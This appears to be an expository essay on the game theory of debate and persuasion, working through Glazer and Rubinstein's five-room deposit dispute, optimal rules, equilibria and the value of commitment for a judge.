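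If the listener expects to hear about the next day, an answer about a later day weakens the case for channel B. Suppose the better channel is the one that wins most days, and that the choice of Tuesday reveals nothing. After an answer about Wednesday, each channel has won one day and three are unknown, so channel B is better with probability 1/2. After an answer about Thursday, the listener infers that channel A won Wednesday. Channel B is then better only if it won both of the remaining days, which has probability 1/4.

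In the expository version, Glazer and Rubinstein add a question about a band. A friend praises the musician on the far left, and students choose between replying that the musician next to him was terrible and replying that the one fourth from the left was. About 66% chose the nearer musician, regardless of which reply was listed first. Glazer and Rubinstein don't say how many students answered.

These surveys are small, but the preferences are probably not flukes. With 58 people, the margin of error on 69% is about 12 percentage points, which still leaves a majority. The meaning of the preferences is less clear. The students chose a reply without explaining why, so they may have found a nearby example more polite or simply thought of it first. Nobody measured whether a listener would treat a reply about Thursday as an admission about Wednesday. Half of the first group also preferred a city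 other than Manila. Glazer and Rubinstein say more experiments are needed to establish the pattern.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested the inference with a game much like the five-room dispute. A judge had to decide whether the average length of five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, was more or less than 5 inches. The judge could not see the sticks, but two contestants could, and each could show the judge one. One contestant would earn money if the judge said "longer" and the other if the judge said "shorter".

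Suppose the first contestant argues for "longer" and shows a 6-inch stick. At face value, this is weak evidence for "longer". But if it is the contestant's longest stick, the other four are shorter, and the average is probably about 4 inches. A judge who expects contestants to show their best stick should therefore move towards "shorter".

Of the 723 participants, 67% had said earlier that a contestant would show the strongest stick available. Weak evidence backfired with this group, who averaged 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant. The other 33% averaged 50.1. Some of them thought that a contestant would avoid extreme sticks to look trustworthy. An earlier sample of 708 people gave much the same result.

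So most people can read a weak choice as an admission, and they appear to do so when they expect the speaker to choose the strongest evidence. Barnett and colleagues didn't manipulate that expectation, so the two groups might also differ in some other way. The sticks also differ in length, which makes some stronger evidence than others, while the rooms and weekdays are all equally good evidence. The experiment therefore supports the inference from what a debater leaves out, but it can't show that people think a debater ought to give a *nearby* reply.

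The participants also saw a stick from the other contestant and gave it more weight than the first, so the second contestant had an advantage when the sticks were equally strong. But a weak second stick could backfire. Participants who had seen a 7-inch stick became slightly more confident in "longer" after the other contestant answered with a 4-inch one.

Real debates provide similar evidence. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, analysed 108 public debates in which the audience voted before and after, and the side that gained more votes won. They looked for words that one side introduced during the open discussion and the other side then used at least twice. The winners took up more of their opponents' points than the losers did, usually to challenge them. Measures of this kind predicted the winner 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

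Better debaters may be better at both answering and persuading, so these results don't show that answering wins votes. The method is also rough, since annotators checked 50 of the shared points and rejected 13 as invalid. These debates also offered no way to measure whether a debater led the audience to the right answer, which is different from winning it over.

### Rules that fit into ordinary words

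The optimal rule has no intuitive meaning. A judge would have to memorise that the bedroom loses to the kitchen or the bathroom but the living room loses only to the bedroom. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that nobody sees such rules in practice because people state rules in natural language, using distinctions that everyone already associates with the subject. People could follow a rule like "Answer a Far Eastern city with a Far Eastern city", for example.

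In their expository version, Glazer and Rubinstein work out how well the listener can do with each of several small vocabularies. The five aspects become facts about five people, whom the debaters can describe only in the words available. The last column of the table gives the best result with one speaker who presents two people, if the listener has to state the rule in the same words.

| Words available | A reply that wins under a best rule | Mistakes in sequential debate | Mistakes with one speaker |
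|---|---|---|---|
| Three men and two women | Someone of the same sex | 7 | 4 |
| Two couples and a single person | The partner of the person just mentioned | 6 | 6 |
| Five neighbours in a row | A next-door neighbour | 5 | 5 |
| An order from highest to lowest | Someone higher | 10 | 10 |

In the first vocabulary, the opener wins if all three men or both women support them, because the other side then has no reply of the right kind. The opener wrongly wins when only the two women support them and wrongly loses in the six states where two men and one woman support them, for a total of 7 mistakes. The five possible openings give only two different winning sets, one for the men and one for the women, while the optimal rule gets five from the same openings.

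The ordering does worst because the winner depends only on which side can cite the person at the top. Nobody ranks above that person, so an opener who can cite them always wins. Otherwise, the other side can cite them in answer to any opening. A judge who ignored the debaters and inspected a single aspect would also make 10 mistakes.

With couples, the opener wins if and only if both members of a couple support them. They win undeservedly in two states. They lose undeservedly in the four states where their supporters are the single person and one member of each couple. The row of neighbours allows finer distinctions, because the people at the ends have one neighbour and the others have two. There, the opener wins undeservedly in two states and loses undeservedly in three.

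The examples only partly support the idea that good replies are relevant ones. With men and women, the listener would still make 7 mistakes if the reply had to be about someone of the opposite sex. With couples, the listener would still make 6 if the reply had to be about someone from the other couple. So a rule that forces the second speaker to change the subject can be just as accurate as one that forbids it. Closeness is better only in the row of neighbours, where requiring a reply about someone who is not a neighbour would lead to 7 mistakes instead of 5.

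The listener needs a definite expectation about the reply, and closeness may be the easiest expectation for strangers to share. This would explain why the students preferred Manila and Wednesday even though no one had told them the rule. It would also mean that a norm of relevance is not inherently more accurate than other norms.

Debate does no better than a single speaker in any of these vocabularies, and with two groups it does much worse. In the cities example, Glazer and Rubinstein note that requiring a Far Eastern city to be answered with another Far Eastern city, and likewise for the other groups, leaves 7 mistakes, while asking one speaker for two cities from the same group leaves 4. The advantage of letting the other side reply came from a rule that could name each aspect separately. A judge who can only tell the parties to stick to the subject may lose that advantage and do worse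 than with a single speaker.

Coarse wording can cause errors even with a single speaker. In Chevaleyre and Maudet's trials with 21 aspects, the best rule they found with three groups was wrong in 47% of states, hardly better than tossing a coin. With seven groups, the error rate fell to 21%.

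## How much depends on what the debaters are allowed to say?

The minimum of 3 mistakes depends on three restrictions that Glazer and Rubinstein place on the debaters: they can only present arguments, they can't lie, and they can't show evidence for the other side. Glazer and Rubinstein also describe two procedures that relax these restrictions and lead to no mistakes.

### Naming three rooms

In the first procedure, the tenant names three rooms and shows no photographs. The landlord wins if and only if they can show that one of the three was dirty.

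If at least three rooms are clean, the tenant names three of them, and the landlord has no photograph that refutes the list. If fewer than three are clean, any list of three includes a dirty room, and the landlord shows a photograph of it. So although nobody proves more than one fact, the right side wins in all 32 states.

The tenant's list is cheap talk, but it still conveys a lot, because the landlord can expose a false one.

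The tenant has to name specific rooms, though. If the tenant claimed only that most of the rooms were clean, the landlord would need three photographs to refute the claim. A tenant who names the hall, the kitchen and the living room claims more than they need to, so one photograph is enough.

The landlord also has to hear the list before replying. Suppose both sides moved at the same time and only the hall and kitchen were clean. The tenant would name those two and one of the three dirty rooms at random. The landlord would have to guess which dirty room the tenant had named, so the tenant would wrongly win two times out of three. A tenant with one clean room would win half the time, and a tenant with none would win two times out of five. The total number of mistakes is 10 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/2 + 2/5, or about 9.6, which is hardly better than inspecting one room and ignoring both parties.

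### Winning with a photograph of a dirty room

The second procedure still bans lies and unsupported claims, but the tenant may now *concede* a room by showing that it was dirty. The rooms are again in a circle, so room 1 follows room 5. If the tenant shows that room i was clean, the landlord has to answer by showing that room i + 1 or i + 2 was dirty. If the tenant concedes room i, the landlord has to answer by showing that room i − 1, i + 1 or i + 2 was dirty.

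| Room the tenant shows | Landlord's winning replies if it was clean | Landlord's winning replies if it was dirty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 2, 3 or 5 |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1, 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2, 4 or 5 |
| 4 | 1 or 5 | 1, 3 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 4 |

If the hall, kitchen and living room were all clean, the tenant shows the hall. The landlord needs to show a dirty kitchen or living room, but both were clean.

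If rooms 1, 2 and 4 (the hall, kitchen and bedroom) were clean, the landlord can answer any clean room the tenant shows, so the tenant shows the dirty bathroom instead. To answer that, the landlord needs a dirty hall, kitchen or bedroom. All three were clean, so the tenant wins with a photograph that, taken literally, supports the landlord.

The same method works for any three clean rooms that aren't consecutive. Two of them are always neighbours, and the tenant concedes the dirty room just before that pair. A tenant with four or five clean rooms always has three in a row. A tenant with two or fewer can't win, because every opening requires three clean rooms in total.

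This procedure never errs either, and it keeps to the limit of two photographs, both genuine. The 3 mistakes in the original model therefore depend on both the limit on length and the rule that nobody may show evidence against themselves.

### Ten claims and five openings

In *Language and Economics* (2002), the economist Barton Lipman explains the mistakes by treating the opening photograph as a coded claim about three rooms. Under the best sequential rule, for example, a tenant who shows the kitchen is in effect claiming that the kitchen, living room and bathroom were all clean, and the landlord wins by showing that the living room or bathroom was dirty.

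The tenant has only five openings to represent the ten sets of three rooms. Lipman notes that under the best rule, three openings stand for one set each and two stand for three sets each. For example, showing the hall means "the hall, the kitchen and some other room".

Concessions double the number of openings to ten, one for each set of three rooms. Letting the tenant add one word to a photograph would work as well. Suppose the tenant shows a photograph of a clean room i and says either "near", to claim that the next two rooms on the circle are also clean, or "far", to claim this of rooms i + 1 and i + 3. Each set of three rooms then has its own combination of photograph and word, and the landlord can refute a false claim with one photograph. The listener in the original model would therefore make no mistakes if the tenant could add one yes-or-no signal.

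A photograph proves one fact. When the landlord could refute any part of a claim and doesn't, the listener can accept all of it.

### How little a rival has to prove

*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) shows that this works far beyond the five-room case. When the speakers have conflicting interests, one of them always has a reason to correct a mistaken conclusion, so the listener can reach the truth even if the speakers can prove very little.

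Lipman gives an example in which a judge has to set damages at the true amount, which is from 1 to 1,000. The plaintiff wants a high figure and has no evidence. The defendant wants a low figure and can prove only that the damages were *not* some particular amount. The judge has time to hear two messages.

The judge does better to hear one message from each side than to take both from the defendant, even though only the defendant has evidence. With two messages, the defendant can rule out only two amounts, which leaves at least 998 states that the judge cannot tell apart. Suppose instead that the plaintiff names an amount and the defendant replies. The judge awards that amount unless the defendant refutes it, in which case the award is the lowest possible. The defendant can't refute the true amount and will refute any other, except perhaps the lowest, so the plaintiff does best by telling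 the truth. Lipman points out that these two messages are more useful to the judge than 500 from the defendant.

In a version from Lipman's *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), a defendant who refutes the plaintiff's figure can replace it with their own. The judge then doesn't need to know which side wants a high award, or even what range of damages is possible. As with the tenant's list, this fails if the two sides speak at the same time.

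The general version allows any number of debaters, who speak in turn. The listener provisionally accepts a claim until someone refutes it and makes another, and goes with the last claim left standing. In Lipman's simplified account, this always leads to the truth under four assumptions:

- Every debater knows the true state and has the same evidence.
- For any two conclusions the listener might reach, one debater prefers the first and another prefers the second.
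- Everyone gets at least one turn, whatever the others say.
- The evidence satisfies a condition that Lipman and Seppi call *refutability*.

The last assumption, refutability, concerns claims that no one can refute. Lipman observes that a person with $20 can prove that they have at least $10 by showing $10, but can never prove that they have no more money hidden away. No evidence can therefore refute a false claim that this person has $50, so the listener places a burden of proof on the claim and accepts it only if someone shows the $50. Refutability requires that, whenever the true state provides evidence against a false claim, some of that evidence also meets the burden of proof for the truth. A debater can then refute the false claim and establish the true one in a single turn.

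To prove this, suppose the listener ended up with a false conclusion. Some debater would have preferred the true one. On their turn, they could have refuted whatever false claim then stood and stated the truth, which nobody could have refuted afterwards. They would have done better, so the debate can't have been in equilibrium.

Lipman argues that refutability is a weak condition, and it holds in many natural cases, such as when debaters can show any fixed number of facts from a list. The first assumption is much stronger. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, count shared evidence and conflicting preferences among the limitations of the earlier work. They remove both by letting the decision maker impose payments on the debaters. Under some technical conditions, their result then requires only that any two states calling for different decisions differ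 in what somebody can prove. The payments are a threat that is never carried out in equilibrium, and the results hold even if debaters can forge evidence at some cost. But a listener who can fine the speakers has much more power than the judge in the five-room dispute.

Without such power, the listener depends on the rival having the right evidence. Suppose the tenant names three rooms, but each of the landlord's photographs of dirty rooms has a 10% chance of being lost, and the tenant knows which ones are missing. A tenant with only two clean rooms can name a dirty room whose photograph is missing as the third, and so wrongly wins 27% of the time. Over all 32 states, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0 to about 3. If the chance of losing each photograph is 14%, the expected number is slightly above 4, and the judge would do better to use the best one-speaker rule, which is to hear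 only the tenant and ask for two photographs.

### More than five rooms

Naming rooms works for any odd number of rooms. With seven rooms, the tenant names four and the landlord has to show that one of those four was dirty. With 21, the tenant names 11. The landlord still needs only one photograph, and there are still no mistakes.

Concessions don't extend in this way. Seven rooms contain 35 sets of four, but the tenant has only 14 openings even with concessions, so some mistakes are unavoidable. It is a coincidence that the five-room case has ten openings and ten sets.

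If each debater can present only one argument, which must favour their own side, the best rule for seven rooms places the rooms in a circle and lets the landlord answer room i only with a dirty room i + 1 or i + 3. The tenant then wins if rooms i, i + 1 and i + 3 were all clean for some i. There are seven such sets of three, and the tenant wrongly wins in the seven states where only the rooms in one of these sets were clean. Any two of the sets share exactly one room, so no set of four rooms contains more than one of them. Each is contained in four of the 35 sets of four, so the tenant rightly wins in 28 of the states with four clean rooms and wrongly loses in the other seven. A tenant with five or more clean rooms always wins.

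That makes 14 mistakes in 128 states, or 10.9%, compared with 9.4% for five rooms. No rule for this procedure does better. Seven openings that each require three clean rooms can cover at most 28 of the 35 states. An opening that required only two would alone create six undeserved wins, which the listener can't offset elsewhere.

For larger numbers of aspects, the available results concern a single speaker. Chevaleyre and Maudet prove that a listener who will accept only one particular set of arguments should make that set as small as possible, so that the decision depends on a single aspect. With 21 aspects, this gives an error rate of about 41%. They also tested randomly generated rules. With about 100,000 acceptable sets of nine arguments, the error rate was 8%, but a listener would have to hear nine proofs and remember the rule. If one side instead names eleven aspects and the other side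 may refute one, the procedure is simpler and the listener makes no errors.

### Is such a listener still limited?

Glazer and Rubinstein exclude these procedures because they want to study how arguments relate to counterarguments, and they say they are not interested in designing the best debates. Lipman gives another reason to study cases where the listener can't learn everything. When full revelation is possible, there are usually so many ways to achieve it that the best rule isn't interesting.

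These are fair reasons for choosing a model, but neither shows that a listener with little time couldn't use the excluded procedures. Glazer and Rubinstein limit the number of arguments because bringing a witness or explaining a finding takes effort, but the tenant can name three rooms without doing either. The judge then only has to check whether the room in the landlord's photograph is on the tenant's list, which is less work than remembering a table of replies.

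Glazer and Rubinstein later adopted a similar view of the listener's limits in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), where a speaker can send any message about two aspects but the listener can check only one. In one example, a judge wants to release a suspect only if two witnesses substantially contradict each other, but has time to investigate just one of them. This judge can listen to a long claim but can't verify all of it, which seems a better description of many real hearings. Some protocols for debate between AI systems rely on the same distinction, with one system choosing a single step of the other's argument for the judge to examine.

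The restriction to arguments makes more sense when a claim is hard to understand. Anyone can follow the claim that three rooms were clean, but if the tenant's three points were technical findings, the judge might need each one explained before knowing whether the landlord's evidence contradicted it. Stating a claim could then take as much of the judge's time as proving it, and a three-part claim would no longer fit in a debate with room for only two arguments.

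## Would the listener still follow the best rule after hearing the arguments?

So far, the listener has been committed to a persuasion rule. The rule influences what the parties choose to show, but once they have spoken, the listener may prefer a decision that breaks the rule.

Suppose an insurer receives a claim for a damaged painting. There is a 40% chance that the painting was in perfect condition before the accident, in which case the insurer should pay in full. Otherwise it was already damaged, and the insurer should pay half. A customer whose painting was already damaged has an old repair bill that proves it, but can hide the bill. All customers prefer full payment to half and half to nothing. The insurer gains 1 by paying the right amount, loses 1 by paying the wrong amount, and gets 0 by refusing to pay. The numbers come from an example in Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper on a single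 speaker.

The insurer's best rule is to pay half to customers who show a repair bill and nothing to those who don't. Every customer with a bill then shows it, and the insurer gains 0.6 on average. But a claim without a bill then proves that the painting was in perfect condition, so the insurer would rather pay it in full. If customers foresee this, they'll hide their bills. If the insurer can't commit to its rule, it gains only 0.2 in every equilibrium.

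### The listener moves last

Glazer and Rubinstein check whether the best debate rule has the same problem by treating the listener as a player who moves last and chooses whichever decision then seems more likely to be right.

They look for a sequential equilibrium, the concept that Kreps and Wilson (1982) introduced in *Sequential Equilibria*, and find one that supports the first optimal rule. Under that rule, the landlord's winning replies are 2 to an opening with room 1, 3 or 5 to room 2, 4 to room 3, 2 or 5 to room 4, and 1 or 4 to room 5. The strategies are as follows:

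- The tenant opens with the first clean room on the list that the landlord can't successfully answer. If there is none, the tenant shows the first clean room.
- The landlord gives the first successful reply available. If there is none, the landlord shows the first dirty room.
- The listener follows the rule.

If the listener follows the rule, neither party can do better by arguing differently, because each makes a winning move whenever one exists and otherwise loses no matter what they show. So we only need to check that the listener wants to follow the rule.

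### What the listener infers

Suppose the tenant shows a clean hall (room 1) and the landlord replies with a dirty kitchen (room 2), so the landlord wins under the rule. If rooms 3 and 4 had both been clean, the tenant would have opened with room 3 and won. If rooms 4 and 5 had both been clean, the tenant would have opened with room 5 and won. So at least one room in each of these pairs was dirty. Five states fit this evidence, and the tenant should win only in the one where rooms 1, 3 and 5 are clean. The probability of that state is 0.2, so the listener is willing to decide for the landlord.

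If the landlord replies with the living room (room 3) instead, the landlord in effect admits that the kitchen was clean. The listener learns nothing about rooms 4 and 5, so four equally likely states remain. The tenant should win in all of them except {1, 2}, which is a probability of 0.75, so the listener decides for the tenant.

A reply with room 4 or 5 proves that the tenant should win. A landlord with no winning reply shows the first dirty room, so skipping the living room means that the hall, the kitchen and the living room were all clean.

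Glazer and Rubinstein work through some of the cases and leave the rest to the reader. The full list is short enough to give here:

| Tenant shows | Landlord replies with | States in which this happens | Probability that the tenant should win | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | {1}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 5}, {1, 3, 5} | 20% | Landlord |
| 1 | 3 | {1, 2}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5}, {1, 2, 4, 5} | 75% | Tenant |
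| 1 | 4 or 5 | {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} | 100% | Tenant |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | {2}, {2, 3}, {2, 4}, {2, 5} | 0% | Landlord |
| 2 | 1 | {2, 3, 5}, {2, 3, 4, 5} | 100% | Tenant |
| 3 | 4 | {3}, {3, 5} | 0% | Landlord |
| 3 | 1 | {3, 4}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 4, 5} | 67% | Tenant |
| 3 | 2 | {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 4, 5} | 100% | Tenant |
| 4 | 2 | {4}, {4, 5} | 0% | Landlord |
| 4 | 1 | {2, 4, 5} | 100% | Tenant |
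| 5 | 1 | {5} | 0% | Landlord |
| 5 | 2 | {1, 4, 5} | 100% | Tenant |

In the two remaining states, one party has nothing to show and loses. The rule's decision is always the one more likely to be correct, so the listener never wants to break the rule. Only three rows leave any doubt about which decision is correct, and each contains one of the rule's three mistakes.

The other optimal rule, under which only the hall defeats the bathroom, passes the same test if the parties choose their photographs the same way.

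### A reply that should never appear

The table covers 14 of the 20 possible combinations of photographs. The other six never appear if both parties follow their strategies, but the listener still needs a belief about each, because the parties decide what to show partly by considering what would happen if they showed something else.

Glazer and Rubinstein discuss the case where the tenant opens with the living room (room 3) and the landlord replies with the bathroom (room 5). The tenant didn't open with the hall, which suggests that the hall or the kitchen was dirty. But the landlord would have shown a dirty hall or kitchen before a dirty bathroom, which suggests that both were clean. These inferences conflict, so somebody has departed from their strategy. Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the listener then believes that the hall, kitchen and living room were all clean, and so concludes that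 the tenant missed an easier win. Given that belief, the listener's best choice is to decide for the tenant, as the rule requires.

Sequential equilibrium requires such beliefs to be the limit of beliefs derived from strategies in which every possible move has some chance of occurring, as the chance of the unexpected moves goes to zero. Kreps and Ramey (1987) explain this condition in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*. It is easy to meet here because both parties know the state, so the listener can assume that they make mistakes more often in some states than in others.

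The same reading applies to three of the other unexpected combinations: room 2 answered with room 4, room 4 with room 3, and room 5 with room 3. In each, a landlord following the strategy would give that reply only if the other four rooms were clean, so the tenant should win.

The last two combinations are less clear-cut, because the rule favours the landlord. If the tenant opens with the bedroom (room 4) and the landlord replies with the bathroom, the listener knows the kitchen was clean but can't tell about the hall or the living room. If either of those was clean, the tenant could have won with a different opening. If both were dirty, the tenant would have lost whichever room they opened with. The listener can reasonably assume that both were dirty, which supports the rule.

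Suppose the tenant opens with the bathroom and the landlord replies with the bedroom. There are two states, {1, 5} and {1, 3, 5}, in which the tenant would have lost with any opening argument. The tenant should win in {1, 3, 5}, so the listener follows the rule and sides with the landlord only if {1, 5} seems at least as likely.

### Choices that matter only to the listener

The equilibrium also depends on what the parties do when several photographs are equally good for them. Glazer and Rubinstein illustrate this with a television producer who wants a guest with strong views. A candidate has a 20% chance of being a hawk, a 20% chance of being a dove, a 30% chance of being a pretender who can talk like either, and a 30% chance of being ignorant. The producer's best rule is to invite anyone who expresses firm views, which leads to the wrong decision only when the candidate is a pretender.

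But if pretenders always talk like doves, someone who talks like a dove is probably a pretender, and the producer will want to turn them away. If pretenders choose between the two with equal probability, someone who talks like a dove is genuine with probability 4/7, and the producer is happy to follow the rule. Pretenders don't care which they do as long as the producer follows the rule.

The debate has a similar weakness. In the equilibrium above, a landlord who is bound to lose shows the first dirty room. Suppose instead that after the tenant opens with the hall, the landlord shows the living room in {1, 2}, the bathroom in {1, 2, 4} and the bedroom in {1, 2, 5}, and that in {1, 2, 4, 5} the tenant opens with the bedroom, which wins just as surely as the hall. These changes hurt neither party if the listener follows the rule. But the hall followed by the living room now appears only in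 {1, 2}, where the landlord should win, so the listener would break the rule after seeing it.

So a listener who hasn't committed to the best rule will still follow it only if the parties have suitable habits. Showing the first available room is a simple habit that works, but the parties' own interests don't require them to adopt it.

### The equilibrium with seven mistakes

The game has other equilibria, and Glazer and Rubinstein call one of them "particularly natural". In it, the tenant opens with the first clean room on the list, whether or not the landlord can answer it. The landlord replies with the next dirty room after it, or with the first dirty room on the list if none comes later.

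The listener can then go through the photographs in order and infer what each choice implies about another room. If the tenant opens with the kitchen, the hall was dirty, and if the landlord replies with the bedroom, the living room was clean. The listener counts the rooms known to favour each side and decides for the tenant if the tenant has at least as many as the landlord.

This rule has seven mistakes:

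| Photographs | What the listener knows | Decision | States where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | Room 1 clean, room 2 dirty | Tenant | {1}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 5} |
| 1, then 3 | Rooms 1 and 2 clean, room 3 dirty | Tenant | {1, 2} |
| 2, then 3 | Room 2 clean, rooms 1 and 3 dirty | Landlord | {2, 4, 5} |
| 2, then 4 | Rooms 2 and 3 clean, rooms 1 and 4 dirty | Tenant | {2, 3} |
| Any other expected combination | At least three rooms that favour the same side | That side | None |

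Four of the mistakes occur when the state begins with 1, 2, meaning the hall was clean and the kitchen was dirty. The listener knows nothing about the other three rooms, so the tenant should win in four of these eight states, and deciding for the landlord would also cause four mistakes. The other three mistakes each come from a different combination.

In the better equilibrium, the same two photographs cause only one mistake, because a tenant with a clean hall and a dirty kitchen opens with another room if that would win. In {1, 3, 4}, for example, the tenant opens with the living room. A clean hall followed by a dirty kitchen therefore suggests a weak case. In the natural equilibrium, every tenant with a clean hall opens with it, so the opening doesn't separate strong cases from weak ones.

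The tenant has no reason to behave differently, because showing a clean hall always wins. Six of the seven mistakes favour the tenant, and the landlord can't prevent them because no reply to a clean hall succeeds.

The landlord's habit of replying with the next dirty room is like that of the students who preferred to answer Tuesday's television report with Wednesday's. If people bring such habits to a debate, they may well reach this equilibrium. The listener would then do worse than under the best rule for hearing only the tenant, which leads to 4 mistakes.

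### Which equilibrium the parties reach

The better rule cuts the listener's mistakes from seven to three only if the parties expect the listener to use it. If they keep their natural habits while the listener applies the optimal table, the number of mistakes rises to 10. For example, the tenant in {2, 3, 4} still opens with the kitchen and loses to a dirty bathroom, although opening with the living room would have won.

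In an even worse equilibrium, the listener learns almost nothing from the photographs. The 30 states in which both parties have something to show can be split into pairs, each with one state that the landlord should win and one that the tenant should win, so that the same two photographs are available in both. For example, {1, 2} can be paired with {1, 2, 3}, with the parties showing rooms 1 and 4 in both. (With the rooms in a circle, {i, i + 1} can be paired with {i, i + 1, i + 2}, {i, i + 2} with {i, i + 2, i + 3}, and {i} with the state where only room i + 1 was dirty.) After any expected combination of photographs, each side is equally likely to be right, so the listener may as well always decide for the landlord. After an unexpected one, the listener can assume that the room the tenant showed was the only clean one, and again decide for the landlord. The parties then have no reason to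 change what they show, and the listener makes 15 mistakes.

The same thing can happen with one speaker. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, describes an equilibrium in which a prosecutor never presents any evidence and the jury always acquits. Jiang considers this a poor prediction of what happens in court, but it satisfies the definition of a sequential equilibrium. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, study a listener choosing between two decisions. They show that with one speaker, the best equilibrium is as good for the listener as committing to a rule in advance, but in the worst one the listener may be right only half as often. In the five-room debate, the listener is right in 29 states in the best equilibrium and 17 in the worst.

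Hart and colleagues make a similar objection to Glazer and Rubinstein's results for a single speaker. At least one equilibrium gives the listener as much as commitment would, but others generally don't, and Hart and colleagues see no good reason to expect the parties to choose the better one.

General theorems, such as those in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion* (Sher, 2011) and *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019), give conditions under which a listener does not need commitment. In the five-room debate, a judge could announce the best rule without being bound by it, and would have no reason to break it if the parties expected the judge to follow it and chose their photographs as in the three-mistake equilibrium. But the parties might not believe the announcement, or might have habits that give the judge a reason to break the rule. A binding rule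 avoids both problems because it leaves the tenant and the landlord in a zero-sum game with only one possible result in each state. The judge then makes three mistakes however the parties choose among equally good photographs.

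## When does a judge gain from announcing a decision rule in advance?

The insurer in the previous section gained by binding itself to a rule that it would later want to break. The judge in the five-room dispute could follow the best rule without committing to it, as long as both parties expected it and had suitable habits. Economists have proved several general results about when a judge does not need to commit. Most concern a single informed party, and some fail when that party has time to show only part of the evidence.

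### A professor with a rejection letter

In an *evidence game*, an informed party chooses which hard evidence to show a judge, who then sets the party's reward. The party wants the highest possible reward, while the judge tries to set it as close as possible to what the party deserves.

Hart and colleagues use the example of a professor negotiating a salary with a dean. Half the time, the professor has no evidence of their worth, and the right salary is 60. A quarter of the time, they have good evidence, such as a letter accepting a recent paper, and deserve 90. In the remaining quarter, they have a rejection letter and deserve 30. The professor can hide a letter but can't forge one.

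Suppose the dean sets the salary after seeing the evidence. A professor with an acceptance letter shows it and gets 90. A professor with a rejection letter would get only 30 by showing it, so they hide it and look just like a professor with no evidence. The dean pays both of them the average of what such professors deserve:

(50% × 60 + 25% × 30) / 75% = 50.

If the dean's loss is the square of the error, the average loss is 50% × 10² + 25% × 20² = 150. A dean who ignored all evidence and always paid 60 would have an average loss of 450.

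Now suppose the dean can announce binding salaries in advance. Let x be the salary for showing nothing and y the salary for showing a rejection letter. The dean would like to set x = 60 and y = 30, but the professor will show a rejection letter only if y is at least as high as x. Subject to that condition, the dean wants to minimise

50% × (60 − x)² + 25% × (30 − y)².

If y were higher than x, then y would be above 30 or x would be below 60, so the dean could reduce the loss by lowering y or raising x. The best policy therefore sets x equal to y, and the best common salary is again 50.

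| Professor's evidence | Deserved salary | Salary without commitment | Salary with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance letter | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| None | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Rejection letter | 30 | 50 | 50 |

The dean wants to see rejection letters in order to pay the people who received them less, but they will show the letters only if the dean promises not to lower their pay because of them.

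### Why the insurer was different

The dean's payoff rises as the salary approaches the right one and falls above it. If the painting was in perfect condition, the insurer's payoff instead falls and then rises as the payment increases, from 0 for paying nothing to −1 for paying half and 1 for paying in full.

Sher shows that a listener gains nothing from commitment if the listener's payoff is a *concave* function of the speaker's. This means that each further step in the speaker's favour helps the listener less than the one before, or hurts more. The condition always holds when there are only two possible decisions, because there is only one step. Glazer and Rubinstein, who first raised the question, had proved the result for a single speaker and a yes-or-no decision. Their insurer could gain from commitment because it had three possible payments.

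Concavity matters because it means that if a large increase in payment would help the judge, a small one would too. Suppose that under the best announced rule, the judge sees some evidence and would now like to pay much more than promised. Paying slightly more would then also help. If that slight increase doesn't change what anyone shows, the judge could have announced it from the start, so the original rule wasn't the best. This argument fails for the insurer, who would like to switch from paying nothing to paying in full when a customer shows no repair bill. Paying half is worse for the insurer than either, and paying in full would lead every customer with a bill to hide it.

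Sher's condition also rules out any gain from deciding by lottery, and again the insurer is an exception. Suppose customers value half payment as much as a 50% chance of full payment. When a claim comes without a bill, the insurer can then pay it in full half the time. Customers with a bill still have no reason to hide it, and the insurer's average gain rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, find a similar link when the informed party, rather than the judge, can commit. For almost all preferences, the informed party gains from commitment if and only if it gains from randomising.

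The five-room dispute with one speaker falls within Sher's conditions, since the judge either returns the deposit or doesn't. The best rule accepts any two clean rooms from the front of the flat (rooms 1 to 3) or both rooms at the back (4 and 5). Suppose the tenant shows the hall and the kitchen (rooms 1 and 2). Tenants in the states {1, 2}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5} have no other winning pair, and everyone else who might show this pair has at least three clean rooms. The tenant is therefore in the right with probability at least 2/3. For the two back rooms, the probability is at least 3/4. A tenant who shows a rejected pair has no winning pair and deserves to lose. So a judge who hears only the tenant, unlike one who also hears the landlord, wants to follow the rule however tenants choose among their winning pairs.

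### A slight preference for the whole truth

Even when some equilibrium is as good for the judge as committing to a rule, the judge may end up in a worse one. Lipman describes an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant at a fixed wage. Suppose the wage is 60, and the applicant is worth 40 or 100 with equal probability and can prove which. If the employer hires only applicants who prove they are worth 100, the average gain is 20. In another equilibrium, nobody proves anything and the employer hires everyone, for an average gain of 10. The better applicants have no reason to prove their worth because they get the job anyway. The employer can avoid this equilibrium by announcing in advance that it won't hire anyone without proof.

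Hart and colleagues avoid it by assuming that people lean slightly towards the truth. A *truth-leaning equilibrium* satisfies two conditions:

- If showing everything pays as well as showing only part, the informed party shows everything.
- There is a tiny chance that the informed party shows everything anyway, perhaps by accident. If the judge sees evidence that nobody was expected to show, the judge therefore assumes that it is all the party has.

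The first condition is enough for the employer. Applicants worth 100 now prove it, so the employer learns that anyone who stays silent is worth only 40.

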